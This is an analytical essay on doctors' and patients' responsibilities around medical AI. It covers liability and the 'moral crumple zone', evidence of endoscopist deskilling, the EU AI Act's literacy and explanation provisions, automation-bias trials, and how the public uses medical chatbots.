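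The medical profession is well placed to write guidance on using AI. A dermatologist who takes biopsies and an intensive-care doctor who has minutes to act need different rules, and medical societies can revise their advice faster than the EU can amend a regulation. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on the safe use of AI. But such guidance is addressed to doctors, so it cannot compel a hospital to hire more staff or a manufacturer to disclose its test results. A patient's lawyer could also cite it against a doctor who lacked the time to follow it.

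### Blame without control

That possibility leads to the main objection to Kudina's emphasis on users. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. Elish compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

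A hospital doctor fits this description closely. She did not design the system and probably did not choose it. As *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* points out, she works within instructions that she, and often her hospital, cannot independently verify. She fails as an overseer if she accepts a wrong result, but rejecting a correct one means ignoring a tool that may be more accurate than she is. Telling her that AI has widened her responsibilities gives everyone else a reason to hold her to account without giving her more control.

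According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a 2026 review that covers liability in the EU, doctors must meet the standard of their specialty, but no such standard yet exists for AI. Until one does, doctors are judged on whether they took due care, and an AI system's opacity makes its errors nearly impossible to recognise. Using an unapproved device is riskier still, because it could be strong evidence of negligence under UK or EU law, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, also from 2026.

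De Boer and Kudina also discuss a proposal by Jason Chung and Amanda Zink that the law treat medical AI like a medical student supervised by a senior physician. Chung and Zink concede that patients almost never sue students over a wrong diagnosis, because the supervising physician has the overriding responsibility. De Boer and Kudina infer that most of the liability would still fall on health care providers.

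However, the EU extended manufacturers' liability to software, including medical AI, when it revised its product liability directive in 2024, according to *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*. The neuro-oncology review notes that doctors are not automatically liable for a technical fault in a device. A patient who can show that the software was defective may therefore have a claim that does not depend on the doctor's conduct.

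Many doctors seem willing to answer for their decisions but not to bear all the liability. In *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a survey and interview study from 2025, physicians insisted on having the final say and on verifying AI output themselves. They also wanted the law to define how far their liability extends, and one proposed that the company behind the system share that liability. Most of the AI experts interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* (2026) assigned final responsibility to health professionals. Some added that unclear training on how to use a system properly could shift responsibility back to its developers.

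These views are consistent if tasks, reasons and liability are treated separately. A doctor can owe her patient an explanation for relying on a program without owing compensation for a fault she could not have detected. In practice, tasks and liability are hard to separate, because negligence law can make a doctor liable for performing a task carelessly. Once hospitals and medical societies recognise checking a program's output as part of a doctor's job, a court can ask whether she checked it carefully enough.

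### Would a seat at the design table help?

De Boer and Kudina acknowledge an imbalance of power, in which government agencies, insurers and large health care corporations rarely consult medical professionals or patient associations before imposing new technologies on them. Their remedy is participatory design, in which clinicians, patients and developers work on a system together throughout its life. Diverse teams should notice soft impacts early, and the participants should gain a shared vocabulary for discussing which changes they want. De Boer and Kudina argue that users can begin adapting AI to their own practice this way without waiting for those in power to change.

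CPME (2024), the committee that represents doctors' associations at European level, similarly recommends that developers start from actual needs in health care and embed AI in clinical pathways.

Participation could correct some of the problems the objection identifies. Nurses and doctors could tell developers that an alert comes too late to be useful, or that a screen leaves no room to record why someone overruled the software. Patients could point out questions that the system never prompts anyone to ask. But most hospitals buy finished products, and most users will never have attended a design workshop. Those who did might find it harder to complain afterwards, since the manufacturer could reply that clinicians had approved the design.

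Participation also does not change who is liable. De Boer and Kudina's reply is therefore not enough on its own, and their remark that health care providers and patients are "in the same boat" weakens it, because a doctor can question the system in ways that a patient cannot. Responsibility should match control more closely. Hospitals should answer for staffing and training, manufacturers for errors that users could not reasonably detect, and doctors for what they could have noticed in the time they had. The requirements for "authority" and "support" in Article 26 are a better start than a design workshop, if regulators enforce them.

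### Do doctors lose skill?

Oversight also depends on doctors' ability to recognise mistakes, and de Boer and Kudina warn that regular use of AI may erode it. They fear that doctors will lose confidence in their own judgement, become unwilling to reach firm conclusions without the system and eventually lose skill.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested for this kind of loss at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the software with those from the three months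 after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

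The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the drop. In line with this suggestion, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their unassisted rate before they had it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most for cancer, hardly changed.

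A Norwegian trial found no comparable loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The difference between their two periods without AI was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a drop of roughly five percentage points.

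Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If detection recovers once doctors stop using the software, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill. Reduced attention would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but it could still harm a patient examined on a day without AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

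The evidence so far only weakly supports de Boer and Kudina's warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found that the evidence of impaired performance came from single studies or weak designs, which could not establish how large or lasting the effects are. Spotting polyps is also a visual search task, whereas de Boer and Kudina worried about doctors' ability to diagnose independently.

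Even so, the Polish result gives hospitals a reason to test whether the people overseeing an AI system remain competent after months of working with it. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system and choose competent overseers, but it does not explicitly require this test. A hospital could schedule some examinations without AI and compare detection rates over time.

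## AI literacy and informed choice

Kudina's third challenge, media literacy, concerns both doctors and patients. A hospital can test whether its doctors are competent to oversee an AI system, but nobody tests its patients. Media literacy usually means the ability to find, judge and use what the press, broadcasters and websites publish. Kudina applied the term to two problems with AI: access to knowledge and informed choice.

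Patients need both information about the AI used in their care and the ability to understand it, and providing one doesn't ensure the other. If a hospital publishes the error rates of its stroke software in a 60-page technical file, its patients have access to the figures, but few could use them. A statistician would understand the figures at once, but she can't make a choice about the software if nobody tells her that it read her scan.

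Informed consent is narrower, because it covers only a patient's agreement to an intervention after learning what it involves. For example, ethicists disagree about whether a doctor who has a woman's consent to remove a mole must also tell her that software ranked melanoma as the most likely diagnosis.

Explainable AI is a set of techniques for showing what influenced a system's output. For instance, a heat map over a lung scan marks the regions that most influenced the result. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that such a map does not show how the system interpreted those regions, and that such explanations can sound plausible without matching how the system works. She thinks patients need something simpler: what the system recommends, how confident it is in practical terms, where it performs badly, and what the alternatives are. Patients can know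 all of this even when nobody can trace how the system works.

### Informed, but with nothing to choose

Sometimes there are no alternatives. Imagine a woman of 55 whose region has one breast-screening programme, which uses AI to read every mammogram. The programme sends her a clear leaflet on what the AI does, how often it misses cancers and how well it performs for women of her age. She understands it and would rather have two radiologists read her images, but the programme doesn't offer that, so she can only accept screening with AI or go without screening.

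Her consent to the screening may be valid, but she has no choice about how to deal with AI, and another leaflet or course would not help her.

The programme might reply that patients do not choose the laboratory's blood analyser either. That is a fair reply if AI is equipment like any other, and a reading without AI might be slower or less accurate. It is less convincing if AI helps shape what the radiologist sees, as Kudina holds, and even less so if the software performs worse for women like this one. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning, partly because the systems can be biased and opaque. Such a right would cost money because it would require continuing to employ radiologists who read without AI. A cheaper compromise would be to let her ask for a doctor to reread the images without seeing the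 AI's result.

### What Article 4 requires

The literacy duty that Parliament and the Council added to the AI Act became Article 4. As adopted in 2024, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. They had to consider what these people already knew, and where and on whom they would use the systems.

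The duty has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the original article. It applies regardless of a system's risk class, so a hospital whose doctors use diagnostic software already has to comply, although most of the Act's requirements for that software will not apply before August 2028.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) softened the article. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any individual a specific level. According to a recital, strict obligations would not suit every kind of organisation and had burdened smaller businesses in particular. The Commission had proposed dropping the duty on providers and deployers and having the Commission and member states encourage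 literacy instead, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament insisted on keeping a duty.

Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows both versions, and they differ less than the dispute suggests. The old article required only best efforts, and the Commission had already said that employers need not measure what their staff knew. But because the old article called for "sufficient" AI literacy, a regulator could at least ask whether radiologists knew enough for the system they were using. Under the new wording, a hospital that ran a reasonable course could have a good defence even if the radiologists learned little from it.

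Employers still have reasons to take the duty seriously. The Commission warned that asking staff to read the instructions for use might be ineffective and insufficient. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, adds in *AI literacy*, its guidance on the amended article, that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. A hospital's training records may therefore matter more in a lawsuit than in an inspection.

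The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge that allow providers, deployers and "affected persons", including patients, to deploy AI in an informed way and become aware of its risks. However, Article 4 does not require anyone to teach affected persons. A hospital has to consider its patients when it decides what staff should learn, so a course for dermatologists ought to cover the skin tones on which the software performs badly. The Commission therefore described the article's protection of affected persons as indirect.

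By "other persons" an organisation may have to prepare, the Commission meant people who deal with AI on the organisation's behalf. These can include clients, but not a patient being scanned, who does not operate anything for the hospital. The amended article also requires the Commission and member states to support literacy, but only by helping providers and deployers. For the wider public, there is little more than a recital suggesting that the Commission and member states could take into account existing European frameworks for citizens' digital skills and for AI literacy in schools.

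### Which patients have a right to know

Two other provisions do concern the people affected. Article 26(11), in the text published by the European Commission, requires deployers to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. *Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's version of the law in force since July 2026, lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

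Both provisions apply only to systems listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk areas. AI medical devices are classed as high-risk under Annex I instead. So when a hospital uses such a device to analyse a patient's lung scan, the Act normally gives the patient no right to be told or to receive an explanation.

van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot, in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)*, reach the same conclusion about Article 86. In health care, they find, it covers decisions about access to essential benefits and services, life and health insurance, emergency calls and the dispatch of help, and emergency triage. A woman could thus demand an explanation if an insurer's software raised her premium but not if a hospital's software missed her tumour. They treat medical devices as wholly excluded, which may go slightly too far. Emergency triage systems are on the Annex III list, so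 triage software that is also a medical device would probably be covered.

Ankolekar is more optimistic. She writes that the AI Act gives patients legal grounds to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, because many clinical systems are high-risk. But she overlooks that Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The software in her example, which gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being malignant, would normally not be covered.

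Kudina's argument is stronger on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people safeguards against decisions based solely on automated processing. Doctors usually make the final decision, so these safeguards do not cover most clinical AI. Human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, notes that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies only where the GDPR gives no such right. A patient with a lung scan can easily end up with no right to an explanation under either law.

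Ankolekar also observes that neither law specifies what makes an explanation meaningful in clinical practice, so a hospital could give a patient a heat map and a percentage and believe it had complied. She would judge an explanation by whether the patient can use it.

For most patients, the remaining protection is national law on informed consent. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot point out that every member state entitles patients to enough information about a treatment to decide whether to have it. Whether patients must also be told about the software behind a recommendation may depend on the country and the case.

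### Rights for patients, or a guide for them

Some critics would close these gaps by giving patients new rights. In *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* (Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine, 2025), Ploug and colleagues argue that risk-based regulation is not enough and that patients need rights, including to an explanation and a second opinion. A second opinion would help the woman in the screening programme, provided the second doctor had not already seen the AI's answer.

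van Kolfschooten (2024), in *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients’ Rights*, proposes to update familiar rights, such as informed consent, and to add new ones, including a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. If courts read the last of these as narrowly as the GDPR's rule, a doctor's signature would be enough to defeat it. Van Kolfschooten admits that a charter alone would not change medical practice. She also warns that people often click to consent to the use of their data without reading the conditions, and that complex AI makes it harder for them to understand what they are agreeing to.

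The Hastings Center, whose journal published Kudina's article, has tried to educate people instead. *Hastings Center Releases Medical AI Ethics Tool for Policymakers, Patients, and Providers* describes the center's interactive guide, A Patient's Journey with Medical AI, which follows an imaginary patient through five encounters with AI, from diagnosis to the evaluation of insurance claims. At each step, users read a summary of the ethical issues and answer multiple-choice questions meant to stimulate discussion.

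The guide addresses access to knowledge. Many patients do not know that AI may draft their consultation notes or help an insurer assess their claim, so they cannot ask about it. The guide does less to give patients a choice. The paper that proposed it acknowledges this limit for insurance, where patients "have no control over how their information is used", according to The Hastings Center's *Understanding a Patient's AI Medical Journey*.

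Telling patients about every use of AI has its own drawbacks. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals notify patients, when appropriate, if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent when relevant. In a January 2026 interview, Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, the law professor I. Glenn Cohen called this a strong position, since many scholars do not think doctors must always disclose such AI, let alone always seek consent. He thought the recommendations as a whole were pretty good.

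"When appropriate" leaves the hospital with the difficult task of deciding when to tell patients. One sensible test is whether the patient could do anything with the information. A patient who learns that software will record and summarise her consultation can object or check the summary. If she learns that a program has only her prescription records, she can mention the tablets she skips. She could do nothing with a notice about the software that schedules the cleaners, and getting such notices would teach her to ignore the useful ones.

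### Does training protect doctors?

The case for AI literacy rests on the assumption that people who understand AI will rely on it more sensibly. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, first released in August 2025, tested whether training is enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult the chatbot GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had deliberately inserted clinically significant errors.

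The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. Their first-choice diagnoses were also 18.3 points less accurate. Patel, a doctor who writes a newsletter on health technology, reports these figures and attributes the drop to "AI exposure". But both groups had access to AI, so the trial measured the harm done by wrong advice, not by AI itself. Only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger than the average.

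Patel also concludes that the problem isn't a lack of education, but the trial can't establish this. Every participant had taken the course, so there is no way to tell whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later simulation study, cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI support if they have also had literacy training. Training may well help doctors use good advice without protecting them from bad advice.

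Experience also gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products should not be wrong so often, and Sánchez cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. Still, very experienced radiologists presumably know more about mammograms than any AI course could teach, yet more than half of their ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

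Hospitals also cannot count on explanations to solve the problem. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining a system's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. It also notes that people defer more to AI when its output is hard to check. Doctors therefore need an independent way to check the output and time to do so.

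### Chatbots at home

Many people now ask chatbots medical questions without a doctor present. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a general practitioner. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

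On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and did not always pick up the model's correct suggestions.

This comes close to directly showing that Kudina was right to separate access to knowledge from the ability to use it. Participants could get the medical knowledge by asking a model, but most still didn't reach the right answer. More medical knowledge alone would have helped little, because the models already had most of what the scenarios required. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what a user has left out.

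Kudina and de Boer's argument about diagnosis fits these chatbots only in part. A chatbot can hold a dialogue, but the triad no longer includes a doctor, so the patient at home has to judge alone what to report and how far to trust the answer. Literacy therefore matters more at home than in a hospital, yet the law supports it less. Article 4 does not apply to private users, and van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot classify chatbots that advise on wellbeing as low-risk, so their makers mainly have to disclose that the chatbots are AI. Cohen points out that such products do not go through a hospital's internal review, and he finds the need to regulate them much clearer.

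In 2022, Frost, Aquino and colleagues discussed an AI symptom checker with 47 Australians for *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025). Most participants supported AI as a source of personal health information but opposed it as a decision-maker or a replacement for talking to a doctor. At home, getting information and making a decision are hard to separate. Someone with a sudden severe headache who asks a chatbot for information at midnight is also deciding whether to go to hospital.

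### Who benefits from literacy?

Of the Australians in that study, 89% had a university degree. The people most likely to benefit from literacy programmes may be much like them, which raises a serious objection to Kudina's emphasis on informed users. According to Ankolekar, between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need to navigate care, with larger gaps among older, poorer and rural people. If safe use depends on the user's knowledge, these patients will bear more of the risk. Rights have the same weakness when patients must know about them and feel able to insist on them.

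Hospitals also differ in their ability to vet AI. Cohen has heard from large American hospital systems that properly vetting a complex new algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000, which many small hospitals cannot afford. Staff at these hospitals would have less reliable information to pass on, even if they understood AI well in general.

The trials also support the objection that literacy cannot replace safe design. Trained doctors followed advice containing planted errors, and very experienced radiologists followed advice from a fake product. A manufacturer that responds to such results by recommending more training is asking users to make up for a fault it is better placed to fix.

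Kudina can answer some of this. She welcomed the AI Act's rules for developers and never proposed literacy as a substitute for them. However well a product is designed, its users still need judgement about patients unlike those in the tests. The participatory design that she and de Boer proposed could also show developers, before anyone relies on the product, what different users fail to understand.

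Kudina does not offer a minimum level of protection for people who never become informed users. Ankolekar's proposals suggest one way to provide it. She wants developers to test explanations on patients, and hospitals to set aside time for discussing AI and train staff to help. If patients cannot say afterwards what the system recommended and what else they could do, the explanation has failed, and the developer or hospital has to improve it. The system and the people overseeing it also have to keep patients safe when they ask no questions.
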